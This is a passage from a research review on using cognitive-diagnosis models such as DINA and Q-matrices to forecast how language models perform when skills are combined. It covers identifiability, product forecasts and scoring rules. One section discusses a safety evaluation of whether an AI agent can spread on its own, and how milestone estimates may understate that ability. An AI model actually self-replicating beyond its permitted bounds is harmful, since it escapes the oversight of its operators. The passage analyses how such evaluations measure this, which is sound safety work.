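Even a correct Q-matrix can leave some skills unmeasurable. Suppose a test contains 6/7 − 4/7 and 3/4 − 3/8 but has no question on common denominators alone. A student who can't subtract numerators will answer each question correctly only at the guess rate, whether or not they can find a common denominator. The test therefore can't distinguish students who have only the common-denominator skill from students who have neither skill, however many students take it. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*.

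The fraction test has this problem on a large scale, because 19 of its 20 questions require subtracting numerators. Its eight skills allow 256 combinations, but Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying showed that the test can sort students into only 58 groups. Half of the combinations fall into two of these groups, which contain an estimated 19% of students. For these students, the test gives no information about six of the eight skills.

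An analysis still produces numbers in such cases, but they come from its assumptions. For students who got every question wrong, the estimated chance of being able to reduce an answer to its simplest form ranged from 18% to 94%, depending on how the analysis assumed the skills were related. At the high end, the analysis implied that these students could do nearly everything except subtract numerators.

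Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying also simulated 5,000 students taking a six-question test of three skills. Two questions needed only the first skill, two needed the first and second, and two needed the second and third. They fitted DINA with the correct Q-matrix to the same answers ten times, each from a different random starting point.

| Skill | Students misclassified, over ten runs | Misclassified when unclear cases are left out | Left unclassified |
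|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Second | 7% to 32% | 4% | 32% |
| Third | 19% to 44% | 4% | 56% |

The last two columns show the paper's remedy, which identifies the combinations of skills that the test can't tell apart and gives no result where the answer depends on the starting assumptions. Errors become rare, but more than half of the students get no result for the third skill.

Tests with held-out combinations still have this problem when a model passes the designer's initial check of each primitive alone but fails the combination. DINA assumes that anyone with all the necessary skills can use them together, apart from occasional slips. Under DINA, the failures to combine soft prompts in a single call, described earlier, would count as slip rates of more than 90%.

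If an evaluator added a column for "combining the two skills", it would be identical to the column for any unlisted skill that all the combined questions need and the separate questions don't. In DINA, two skills required by exactly the same questions act as a single skill, so the evaluator can't tell from the answers which one is missing. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs new questions that require one without the other. Wu, Manning and Potts did something similar when they separated high variable numbers from deep nesting in COGS.

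### Estimating the Q-matrix from answers

Experts can get the Q-matrix wrong, so an alternative is to estimate it from students' answers. *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix* (Liu, Xu and Ying, 2013) explains how with three questions: 2 + 3, which needs addition; 5 × 2, which needs multiplication; and (2 + 3) × 2, which needs both. In a hypothetical class where nobody slips or guesses, 60% of students solve the first question, 50% solve the second, and 40% solve both. The third question should then be solved by 40% of students if it needs both skills, but by 60% if it needs only addition. The method compares the shares predicted by every possible Q-matrix with the observed shares, both for single questions and for sets of questions, and picks the closest match.

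Liu, Xu and Ying proved that, under certain conditions, this finds the right Q-matrix as the number of students grows. Each skill must have one question that requires only that skill and at least one other question that requires it. The students must be a random sample from a population in which every combination of skills occurs, including none. The number of skills must also be known. The method recovers the columns but not their names, so someone still has to look at the questions in a column and decide what they have in common.

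The conditions are stricter when the slip and guess rates are unknown. In *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, Gu and Xu (2018) proved that DINA then has three necessary and sufficient conditions. Each skill must have a question that tests it alone, and each must appear in at least three questions. After one single-skill question per skill is set aside, no two skills may appear in exactly the same remaining questions. If any of these conditions fails, some other Q-matrix or set of rates could explain the answers equally well.

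Merged units can violate the requirement that every combination of skills occurs. Liu, Xu and Ying point out that if everyone who has one skill also has another, and vice versa, no set of answers can show whether a question needs the first, the second or both. This would happen if all the models had the same merged unit. The estimate could then at best treat the two skills as one. That might describe the models correctly, but the evaluator would have to give up the original list to see it.

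### Language models as test-takers

Several groups have recently applied these methods with language models in place of students. Most of the models are small or old, so their scores don't show what current systems can do.

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA to the answers of 2,765 models on 903 hard competition-style mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by the similarity of their text and solutions, which gave 28 skills and a starting Q-matrix with one skill per problem. They then used the models' answers to revise this matrix. One problem asks for the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The starting matrix listed only "range of functions", and the revision added "solve equations", which the solution involves. For another problem, the revision replaced a skill about complex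 numbers, which appear only in passing in the solution, with solving equations and the range of functions.

These revisions are sensible, but the average slip rate was still about one half, so a model credited with every skill a problem needed would fail it about as often as solve it. Liu, Xu and Gu attribute this to the difficulty of the problems. The results from educational testing suggest another explanation, that the list still leaves out skills the problems need. The slip rate would also be high if models failed to combine skills, or if they had only partly learned skills that the analysis treats as either present or absent.

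To check the method, the researchers simulated answers that followed DINA exactly. They started from a Q-matrix with about 5% of its entries wrong. The results below are for 30 skills, with slip and guess rates of 30% and moderate trust in the starting matrix.

| Simulated test-takers | Questions | Questions with all their skills right | Test-takers with all 30 skills classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
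| 500 | 1,000 | 86% | 51% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 94% |

Adding test-takers improves the estimated Q-matrix, but classifying each test-taker well requires more questions. That matters to a forecaster, who usually wants to know about one model. The simulations are also a best case because they assume DINA, which real models may not follow. The supporting theory requires every combination of skills to occur among the test-takers, and 28 skills have about 268 million combinations. The good results with 30 simulated skills suggest that the method can work when this condition isn't met, at least if DINA is true.

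In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed more models and questions but did not use the answers to revise the Q-matrix. They had GPT-4o-mini name the skills that each of 9,523 benchmark questions needed, then grouped the resulting 13,276 phrases into 100 skills. They estimated how well 3,811 models had mastered each skill using a more flexible method related to DINA, which treats mastery as a matter of degree.

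Three people with engineering degrees judged a sample of 780 pairs of questions and skills, and for 84% of them a majority agreed that the question needed the skill. This checks for unneeded skills in the list, the error that inflates guess rates. As Arda and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't check for missing skills, which inflate slip rates. The list also depends on what the labelling model is given. On questions with reference solutions, the overlap between two sets of labels was 0.73 when the model was given only the questions both times, but 0.37 when it was given the solutions in one of the two runs.

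The skill scores hardly changed when the researchers retrained their system, with an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. But the system used the same Q-matrix each time, and a wrong Q-matrix could give equally stable scores. A better test is whether a model's score for a skill helps predict its accuracy on new questions that need the skill. The correlation between that score and that accuracy was 0.35 among models with the same overall accuracy, 0.135 after the researchers controlled for accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, and only 0.02 after they controlled for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 subtasks. Scores for 100 named skills therefore added little to predictions based on a model's accuracy on each type of task.

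A rival system that learned its own unnamed dimensions was somewhat better at predicting answers to individual new questions. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, it rated the correct one as more likely to be correct 75% of the time, against 72% for SkillEval. SkillEval was better at ranking models within each benchmark. But when Arda and colleagues left two benchmarks out of training, SkillEval predicted individual answers on them no better than chance overall. In one of those benchmarks, 23% of questions involved a skill with no training questions, so missing skills can explain only part of the failure.

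Prediction can look much better within familiar benchmarks. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used 35 mathematical abilities to diagnose 41 models and reported 80% to 89% on the same measure for unseen questions from the same benchmark. Its estimates were weak for abilities with fewer than ten questions. Good predictions don't show that the abilities are the models' own units, since a score for each type of task might predict just as well.

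### Whether models share one set of skills

All these methods combine answers from many test-takers, which makes sense only if the same Q-matrix applies to all of them. Students who learned the same method in class may come close to this, but there is less reason to expect it of models. Khandelwal and Pavlick's results suggest that a model may reach one answer in two steps and a similar one directly, and another model may do the reverse. An estimated column would then be a compromise that may not describe any of the models. Many models on public leaderboards are also variants of a few base models, so they are far from the independent test-takers the theory assumes.

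*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) looked for shared structure in the successes and failures of eight models. It compared them with human learners, for whom some mathematical concepts are prerequisites for others. The models often violated these dependencies, and their knowledge overlapped little from one model to another.

Arda and colleagues looked for pairs of skills where most models that had mastered the first had also mastered the second, but not the reverse. For example, 52 of the 55 models that had mastered dice-roll problems had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but only 52 of the 167 that had mastered the divisibility rules had mastered dice-roll problems. The researchers then searched for such pairs separately in the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families. For any two families, only 9% to 31%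 of the pairs found in either were found in both.

This is weaker evidence of different units than it looks. The links depended heavily on the cut-off used to define mastery. In the analysis of all the models together, a cut-off of 50% expected accuracy gave 304 direct links, but only 29 of these also appeared with cut-offs of 40% and 60%. Some of the disagreement between families is therefore probably noise. Even a real difference could mean that the families learned the same units to different degrees.

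Estimating a separate Q-matrix for each model family would make it more plausible that the models share units, but it would leave fewer test-takers for each estimate. In simulations by Liu, Xu and Gu with 30 skills and 1,000 questions, estimating from 500 test-takers with moderate trust in the starting matrix raised the share of correct entries only from about 95% to 95.5%. With that few models, the estimate depends heavily on the evaluator's starting list.

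## What the mismatch does to the forecast and its score

The obvious way to forecast performance on a combination of skills is to multiply the scores on the separate skills. If a model succeeds 80% of the time at each of two skills, the product forecast for a task that needs both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Researchers often use this product as the standard a model should meet, though few people would defend it as a theory of how models work. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) took pairs of school mathematics problems and made the answer to the first a number in the second. They expected accuracy on the pair to equal the product of the accuracies on the two problems, and called the difference between actual and expected accuracy the reasoning gap. Most of the models they tested, which are now long out of date, fell below the product.

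The rule also has some support. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) describes image generators, trained on a small artificial set of concepts, whose ability to combine concepts depended on the product of their abilities on each one. If two skills each rise from 30% to 90%, their product rises from 9% to 81%, so a combination can seem to appear suddenly while its parts improve steadily.

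### What the product forecast assumes

If success means getting both steps right, this equation always holds:

P(both right) = P(A right) × P(B right, given that A is right)

Both probabilities on the right-hand side refer to the combined task. The product forecast replaces them with scores from separate tests, which is safe only if three conditions hold. The combined task must present the same kind of cases as the separate tests, the model must do each step as well in combination as alone, and success on one step must be independent of success on the other. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) state two of these conditions explicitly when they use the product: a model's success rates must be the same alone and combined, and its successes must be independent within a run.

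Hosseini and colleagues tested whether combining two problems makes either one harder. Several models solved the first problem less often when a second one followed it, even though the first did not depend on the second. Some models did worse on the second problem than when it was given alone, even after solving the first. Accuracy on the second problem fell little when the first was merely present in the prompt, so most of the drop came from having to use the earlier answer.

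Even when all the conditions hold, the way evaluators count attempts can make the forecast too high. Many evaluators credit a model with a skill if any one of several attempts succeeds. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 25% of the time and has eight attempts. It has a 90% chance of solving a given step at least once, and multiplying the figures for the two steps gives a forecast of 81%. But the whole task needs both steps in the same attempt, which happens 6.25% of the time, so the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is only 40%. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the product of the separate figures is always too high in this situation, unless the model never fails a step or never solves one.

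### Three departures from 0.64

Suppose first that A and B are two names for what one learned unit does. The unit handles 80% of cases and fails on the rest, whichever skill the question tests. If the case determines whether the unit fails, the model gets both steps right in 80% of combined cases, not the 64% found by multiplying the two success rates. If the unit instead failed at random on each use, the figure would still be 64%.

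If two skills each succeed in 80% of cases, dependence between them can put their combined accuracy anywhere from 60%, if they never fail on the same case, to 80%, if they always fail together. A combined accuracy outside that range means there is another problem, such as skills tested on different cases, a loss of accuracy when the skills are combined, or a model that doesn't go through both steps.

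The effect grows with the number of steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a safety evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could spread on its own. They split the tasks into milestones and started the agent ten times from a prepared state at each one. On one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all forty runs, and Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700, with 97.5% credibility. That calculation treats the uncertainty about each milestone as independent of the uncertainty about the others. If a single ability decided all four milestones, so that any run in which it worked would pass them all, forty failures would only put the success rate below about 9%.

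This invented alternative is extreme, and nothing suggests that those models were near success. But the error would be dangerous because the forecast would understate what a model can do. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates from milestones can understate how often an agent completes the whole task, possibly because the milestones share units or because an agent working by itself may reach states quite unlike the prepared ones.

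In the second departure, the combination is a merged unit. The model goes straight from the question to the answer, with its own accuracy, which might be 0.95 or 0.10. The forecast is still 0.64, because the forecaster has measured two skills that the model doesn't use for this question. Khandelwal and Pavlick found an r² of 0.00 between success on the steps and success on the whole. We would expect this result if merged units were common, though other failures could produce it too.

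The third departure is a divided primitive. Suppose that skill A covers an easy kind of case, which the model gets right 88% of the time, and a hard kind, which it gets right 8% of the time. Hard cases make up 10% of the items that test A alone, so the measured accuracy is:

0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.80

In the combined task, 60% of the cases are hard. Accuracy on A is then:

0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.40

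Multiplying by 0.8 for skill B gives 0.32, half the forecast. Something similar happened with the carry rule in addition, where adding more numbers made the ambiguous carries about three times as common. The product rule still works in this example, since a forecaster who knew the two kinds of case and their shares could multiply and get the right answer. The error comes from the list, which has one entry where it needs two.

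### What the score rewards

In a prediction evaluation, the evaluator grades the forecast to learn about the forecaster. Chan wants forecasters' accuracy to come only from some insight into how a model's results generalise. When the list of skills is wrong, a forecaster can be accurate without that insight, or have it and still be inaccurate.

| What the forecaster knows | Forecast | What the model does | Result |
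|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses two separate skills, and combining them has no cost | 0.64 | Exactly that | 0.64 |
| Only the two scores, which the forecaster multiplies | 0.64 | Uses a merged unit that is right 64% of the time | 0.64 |
| Only the average result on earlier combinations, 0.32 | 0.32 | Meets many more hard cases of skill A | 0.32 |
| Exactly how the model joins A to B, but not that A has a hard kind of case | 0.64 | Meets many more hard cases of skill A | 0.32 |

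The forecasters in the second and third rows get full marks without understanding how the model combines anything. The forecaster in the last row understands this perfectly, but the forecast is off by a factor of two because the designer's list is missing an entry.

The scoring rule can make matters worse. A common rule for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Lower is better, and someone who says 50% for every question always gets 0.25. If a forecaster says 64% for every question and the model's real accuracy is q, the expected score is:

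(0.64 − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is the best score anyone could get by giving one probability for every question.

| How the model handles the combination | Real accuracy | Score for saying 64% | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent skills | 0.64 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| One shared unit | 0.80 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| A merged unit that works well | 0.95 | 0.144 | 0.048 |
| Skill A with many hard cases | 0.32 | 0.320 | 0.218 |

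The forecaster gets a better score in the third row, where the forecast is off by 31 points, than in the first, where it is exactly right. Even a poor forecast can easily score well on questions that a model nearly always gets right. The yes-or-no predictions in Chan's example have the same problem, since a forecaster who always predicts "yes" is right 95% of the time in the third row and 64% of the time in the first.

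A judge can remove this distortion by subtracting the best possible score, which leaves only the squared error of the forecast. Chan suggests comparing the forecaster with a control group, which is another partial remedy because both face the same questions, easy or hard. But in the last row, a control group that answered 50% throughout would score 0.25 and beat the forecaster who had studied the model's separate skills. The regulator would then have evidence that the developer understood the model less well than people who knew only its size.

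Chan also suggests grading the reasoning behind a forecast. This would help most with forecasts that were right by luck, if the judge has some independent evidence of how the model reaches its answers. It would help less when the list of skills is wrong, because a judge who trusts the same list will find nothing wrong with the reasoning and may attribute the forecast's error to the model being unpredictable.

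### How far a designer's structure shows up in training

These effects would matter little if models usually learned the parts that designers list. The most direct evidence comes from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, where Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which models learn tasks. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word into capitals or turning "run" into "running", and chained some of the operations into 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at about 20 points during the first trillion tokens of pretraining. They counted a task as having "emerged" at the first point where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

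If a model builds the composite from the listed parts, the parts should emerge before it or at the same time. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in 3 it emerged before both. If the order were random and there were no ties, a composite with two parts would emerge last only a third of the time and first another third. So the designer's structure does affect the order in which skills emerge during training.

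However, the test is lenient. The saved copies were tens of billions of tokens apart, so a composite that emerged slightly before its parts could count as a tie. A composite that never emerged also counts as coming after its parts. And a composite might emerge later simply because it is harder. Liu, Sun and colleagues say that their chains describe how they designed the tasks, not the model's own basic parts.

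The three cases in which a composite came before both parts all involve the task "first letter". In the paper's examples, the simple version gives the model a sentence, "the cat went up the tree", and the answer is "t", while the composites use a single word, as in giving the first letter of the French for "hello". Finding the first letter of a word may well be easier than finding the first letter of a sentence, which could explain the order. If so, one entry on the list covers two kinds of case, and the separate test measured the harder one. This would be the third departure in reverse, and a product forecast would come out too low.

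Tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use one list of skills for many models, but the result depends on defining emergence by a fixed accuracy threshold. When the researchers instead defined it as reaching a certain share of a model's own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5.

### A forecast from the model's activations

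Liu, Sun and colleagues also tried to forecast how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, using the model's internal activity instead of a product. For each task, they gave the model prompts with solved examples and recorded its activations just before it answered. The average of these activations over many prompts is the task's *function vector*, which ideally captures the operation the model is about to perform and not the word it will perform it on.

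They held out one composite task at a time. Their forecast of its accuracy at training step t was a weighted sum of the accuracies of the other tasks at the same step:

forecast(t) = w₁ × a₁(t) + w₂ × a₂(t) + …

Here a₁(t) is the accuracy on the first of the other tasks, and so on. The weights depend only on the function vectors, and tasks whose vectors are close to the held-out task's vector generally have the most influence. For example, to forecast accuracy on translating French into English written in capitals, the method could use the curves for translating French, for putting words in capitals, and for similar composite tasks.

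With all the other tasks available, the forecasts missed the true accuracy by about 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With only the simple tasks available, the error rose in all nine models, and the average increased by 0.135 to about 0.24. Yet the average r², which here measures whether the forecast curve rises and falls with the real one, fell only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.69, and r² rose in two models.

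The simple tasks were therefore quite useful for predicting *when* a composite would improve, but much less useful for predicting how high its accuracy would be. Results on the other composites evidently supplied information that results on the parts lacked. A general difficulty in combining skills, shared by many composites, would have this effect, but so would any mismatch that the composites had in common. The level of accuracy matters more than the timing of improvement to a forecaster who has to say whether a model will succeed.

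This method could not be used as it stands in a prediction evaluation, because the held-out task's function vector comes from running the model on that task. The researchers kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly, so they had to check its answers against the correct ones before making the forecast. A model that cannot do a task at all has no function vector for it. The paper's claim that it predicts these tasks without evaluating them is true of the accuracy curve during training, but not of the task itself. The reported results cover 26 composites and leave out tasks whose accuracy hardly changed, mostly those that involved reversing a word, where accuracy stayed near zero.

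A permissible version of the forecast would have to estimate the held-out vector from the vectors of its parts. Liu, Sun and colleagues measured how well such estimates match the real vectors, but only to choose the settings of their method. Nobody knows how accurate the forecasts would be with estimated vectors.

### When the list is right and the combination still fails

Some models have the listed parts but can't combine them, so a result below the product is not by itself evidence that the list is wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, show mathematically that models can fail to combine parts even under the most favourable conditions.

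Lippl and Stachenfeld analyse *kernel models*, a simplified stand-in for neural networks. A kernel model represents its inputs in a fixed way and learns only how to weigh that representation to produce an answer. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. This assumption builds the designer's parts into the model, so there is no mismatch.

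They prove that such a model can respond to a new input only by adding up values, one for each component and for each combination of components that it saw in training. For an input with two components, its answers are:

- on training examples: f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)
- on held-out pairs: f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

The last term in the first line lets the model memorise any training set. It is missing in the second line because the pair is not in the training set. The model can therefore, at least in principle, learn to add two hidden numbers and apply this to new pairs, but it cannot learn to recognise whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose that A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and that the model predicts "same" when the sum of the two items' values exceeds a threshold. If it is right about the held-out pairs A–C and D–F, both sums exceed the threshold. The pairs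 A–F and D–C use the same four values, so their sums have the same total. At least one of them must therefore also exceed the threshold, and the model will wrongly predict "same" for that pair.

Even addition does not come out quite right. Training favours solutions with small weights, which spreads the credit for each answer over the components and the memorised pair. On a new pair, the memorised share is missing, and the answer is too small. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*. When the values average zero and the training set contains every pair in which at least one number comes from a set of p values, the model answers with the true sum multiplied by:

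m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S measures how strongly the representation encodes each single component. At its maximum of 0.5, the representation contains nothing about pairs and m is 1, so the model's answers are right. When S is 0.4 and p is 1, m is 0.67, and the model gives 4 where the correct answer is 6. Raising p to 4 brings the model's answer up to 5.3. Even if the list of skills were correct, an evaluator would see perfect results on the training pairs and a consistent error on the held-out ones.

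A second problem is that holding out more feature combinations from training can lead a model to learn a shortcut, even though it makes the test look stricter. In another task, a cue indicates which of two features determines the answer. When the designers held out the largest group of combinations, the cue alone was enough to predict two thirds of the remaining training data. Many of the models relied on it and got every held-out case wrong. When the designers held out fewer combinations, the cue was less useful and a much wider range of models got everything right.

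Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same patterns in three kinds of image-recognition network trained on pairs of digits or photographs. The networks' sums were too small by a roughly constant factor, and on the task with the cue, they did worse than chance when the largest group was missing. The theory does not predict the size of these errors in deep networks. The researchers also did not test language models, which change their representations as they learn and may not be subject to the limits at all.

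### The cost of combining in recent models

Combining tasks also appears to lower accuracy in much stronger systems. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected tasks that a model had solved in three out of three attempts and put several unrelated ones in one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on difficult science questions fell by about 7 percentage points when it had to answer ten at a time. If a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 93% on each of ten tasks, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

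The likely cause is that models reason less about each task when there are more of them. Across the open models and types of task, the typical reasoning per task fell roughly as k^−0.54, where k is the number of tasks, so a task in a group of ten got about 29% of the reasoning it got alone. The loss was largest on tasks that needed long reasoning. Claude Opus 5 lost less than one point in groups of six across the whole set of science questions, including those it could not reliably solve, so the loss varies a good deal with the questions and the size of the group.

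A forecaster could allow for this effect from the model's own results with groups of another size, without knowing anything about learned units. A model mostly failed the same tasks when the group size changed, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation between different models was only 0.24, so results from other models would be a poor guide.

Evaluators can easily mistake a missing entry on the list for a penalty of this kind. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a strong model to divide 354 competition-style mathematics problems into milestones, then tested six models, all now old, on each milestone alone and on the whole problem. In 33% to 48% of the problems, a model solved every milestone at least once in eight attempts but never solved the whole problem, even when it had the list of milestones and all their answers. Removing likely grading errors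 lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

Wang and colleagues call this a composition gap. But the final step turns the milestone answers into the solution, and they did not test it separately because that would have given the answer away. A model that has every milestone answer and still fails may simply be unable to do that step. The size of the gap also depends on how they chose the problems, since they kept only those on which one small model had solved the milestones but failed the whole problem. Dividing a problem into more parts also makes the test of the parts stricter, because the model has to pass every one. Two evaluators who divide the same problem differently could therefore disagree about whether the model can do the parts.

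### Applying the right skill at the wrong step

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found failures where the skills themselves were not in doubt. They used symbols for simple operations. One symbol meant "replace each word with its opposite" and another meant "swap the two words", so "Rich Humble" with both symbols became "Proud Poor". The prompt contained examples of each operation alone and a few of both together. They tested 12 open models on nine such combinations.

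Adding examples of the combination helped, as expected, but adding examples of the separate operations usually made the models worse at combining them. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and did so more often when they were given more examples of that operation. They seemed to be matching the question to whichever examples had similar symbols, without treating it as a two-step problem.

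Writing out the intermediate step did not reliably fix this. In one case, a model correctly turned "Grow Respect" into "Shrink Disrespect", but then performed both operations again when it should only have swapped the words. Labelling every example with the step it belonged to, and marking the other steps as missing, helped more. With 30 examples of each operation and two of the combination, the 12 models averaged 64% accuracy with plain examples, 67% with written steps and 73% with labelled steps. The models learned no new skill from the labels, so at least part of the failure was in deciding when to use each skill. The study did not include the strongest models of its time, and current models may not need such help.

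A forecaster therefore has to predict the prompt too. An evaluator might reasonably include more examples of each primitive to make sure the model has it, and this could lower the model's score on the combination.

A model's errors do not reliably show why it failed. Models that performed only one operation in these tests plainly failed to combine the two. But in the digit experiments of *When Skills Fail to Compose*, most wrong answers matched neither skill alone. When the same researchers had models edit records, the earlier edit survived in 60% to 72% of outputs and the later one in only 10% to 30%.

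Running the steps in separate calls is more informative. If the combined task often includes a kind of case that is hard for skill A, the model will also meet it in the first call, and accuracy will stay near 0.32. If the model can do each step separately and only has trouble doing them together, accuracy should return to about 0.64. In the digit experiments, it returned to the product of the separate scores, or close to it. A model that has learned the steps as one merged unit can do better in one call than in two, because its direct route is more reliable than the steps on the evaluator's list.

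## Ways to find the units a model uses, and their limits

An evaluator who distrusts a list of skills could try to derive a better one from the model. Researchers have done this using test scores, activations, experiments that alter the model's computation, and weights. These methods find different kinds of units, and researchers have used few of them to forecast anything.

### Patterns in benchmark scores

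Factor analysis needs only a table of scores. Psychologists developed it to study human abilities. It finds groups of tasks on which the same test-takers tend to do well and explains each group by a hidden ability, called a factor. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied it to 60 language models and 44 benchmark tasks, using this equation:

score of model i on task j = θᵢ₁λⱼ₁ + θᵢ₂λⱼ₂ + … + θᵢ₈λⱼ₈ + remainder

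Each θ is a model's strength on one factor. Each λ, called a *loading*, measures how much the task depends on that factor. The remainder is specific to the task. The method fits the loadings to reproduce the correlations between tasks as closely as possible. Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors and had two language models name each one based on the tasks with the highest loadings on it.

Some factors don't match the categories an evaluator would probably use. Two tasks from the same language benchmark, one on spotting paraphrases and one on whether a sentence answers a question, loaded on different factors. A summarisation task and a mathematics benchmark loaded on the same factor, which the researchers call "precision and fidelity". Some of the loadings are also too weak to justify the factors' names. The highest loadings on "social and ethical judgment" are 0.38, for classifying online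 comments, and 0.33, for a general exam benchmark. A loading of 0.38 means the factor accounts for about 14% of the variation in a task's scores.

The eight factors changed little when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, or any one task. But stable factors may not be the models' units, because many different sets of factors fit the same correlations equally well. Suppose task A has loadings of 0.8 and 0.3 on two factors, and task B has loadings of 0.3 and 0.8. The factors account for a correlation of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.48, and each task seems to depend mostly on a different skill. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives loadings of 0.778 and 0.354 for A, and 0.778 and −0.354 for B. The correlation is still 0.48, but now both tasks seem to depend mostly on one general ability, with a second factor that helps on A and hurts on B. Researchers pick the rotation that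 is easiest to interpret. Maimon and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the one correct set of skills.

A more basic limit is that factor analysis describes differences between models, not the parts of any one model. If all 60 models do something equally well, that ability has no effect on the correlations, so no factor will represent it. If two separate mechanisms both improve as models get larger, they will look like one factor.

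The factors can still be useful for prediction. From a new model's scores on 12 tasks, the researchers could estimate its other scores fairly accurately. The estimates were worse when the researchers fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and applied them to newer ones. The average squared error, in standardised scores, was 0.10 for the earlier models and 0.32 to 0.42 for the newer ones. Maimon and colleagues think the newer models have improved within the same structure, but the larger errors could also mean that the structure has begun to change.

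Scores also allow a cruder check, which can show that a list is wrong but can't supply a better one. *SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts packaged instructions for AI agents to the model that will follow them. It breaks down what the packages require into 26 basic capabilities, each with several levels. For shell commands, the first level covers simple commands such as listing files, the second adds loops, and the third requires complex text processing. Chen and colleagues define these capabilities from the tasks, without reference to any model, so they are an evaluator's primitives. They give models small tests at each level. If a model passes at a higher level and fails at a lower one, they conclude that the levels are wrong, revise them and test again.

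A model that has merged two skills into one unit may pass a higher-level test and fail a lower-level one. For instance, it may give the birth year of a film's director but be unable to name the director. A single reversal like this may also be chance. If a model passes 90% of the tests at each level, 9% of random pairs with one test from each level will show a reversal. The ordering may also be wrong for one model and right for the others, in which case revising it for all of them would be a mistake. A list that passes this check for reversals may only be in the right order of difficulty, which is weak evidence that its skills match any model's units.

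### Directions in a model's activations

Activations can reveal how a single model organises its material. Kang and colleagues extracted the directions introduced in the first section from two models' activations on 50,000 worked mathematics solutions. They combined the activations from all the layers and used *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which the solutions vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. To name a direction, they showed GPT-5 the solutions at its two ends and asked how they differed.

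Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B gave different lists. Llama's third direction runs from short arithmetic answers to long rigorous proofs, and the researchers found no clear counterpart in Qwen. Other differences are less convincing. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researchers' observation that calculus is at the positive end of Llama's first direction and the negative end of Qwen's is not evidence of a difference. GPT-5 labelled the opposite ends "conceptual discrete reasoning" in Llama and "combinatorial strategy proofs" in Qwen, but these labels could describe much the same solutions. Since both models read the same material, comparing their scores for each solution would be a better test than comparing GPT-5's labels.

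Kang and colleagues used the directions mainly to choose training data. They ranked the solutions along a direction and trained the model on those nearest one end. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, including those for two data sets that other researchers built from a human-written list of skills.

| Training data | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50.0% | 86.0% | 20.0% | 52.0% |
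| Human skill list, existing solutions | 31.0% | 49.0% | 7.0% | 29.0% |
| Human skill list, solutions by GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 85.0% | 25.0% | 56.3% |
| The model's own direction | 60.8% | 84.5% | 28.0% | 57.8% |

The paper's main gains, up to 20% on MATH-500 and 41% on AMC, are relative to random selection. The advantage over the better human list averages only 1.4 percentage points. The data sets also differ in who wrote the solutions and how long they are, and Kang and colleagues attribute the poor results in the second row to short solutions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the model's own directions are better than a human list.

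Trying every direction with a full training run would be expensive, so the researchers tested whether short trials could identify the good ones. Across 20 sets of data chosen by direction, Llama's accuracy after training on 1,000 examples had a correlation of 0.73 with its accuracy after the full run. Short trials can therefore save money, but each one is a small version of the full run it is used to predict. The 20 sets are also not fully independent, because they come from 10 directions that each split the same 50,000 solutions into two halves.

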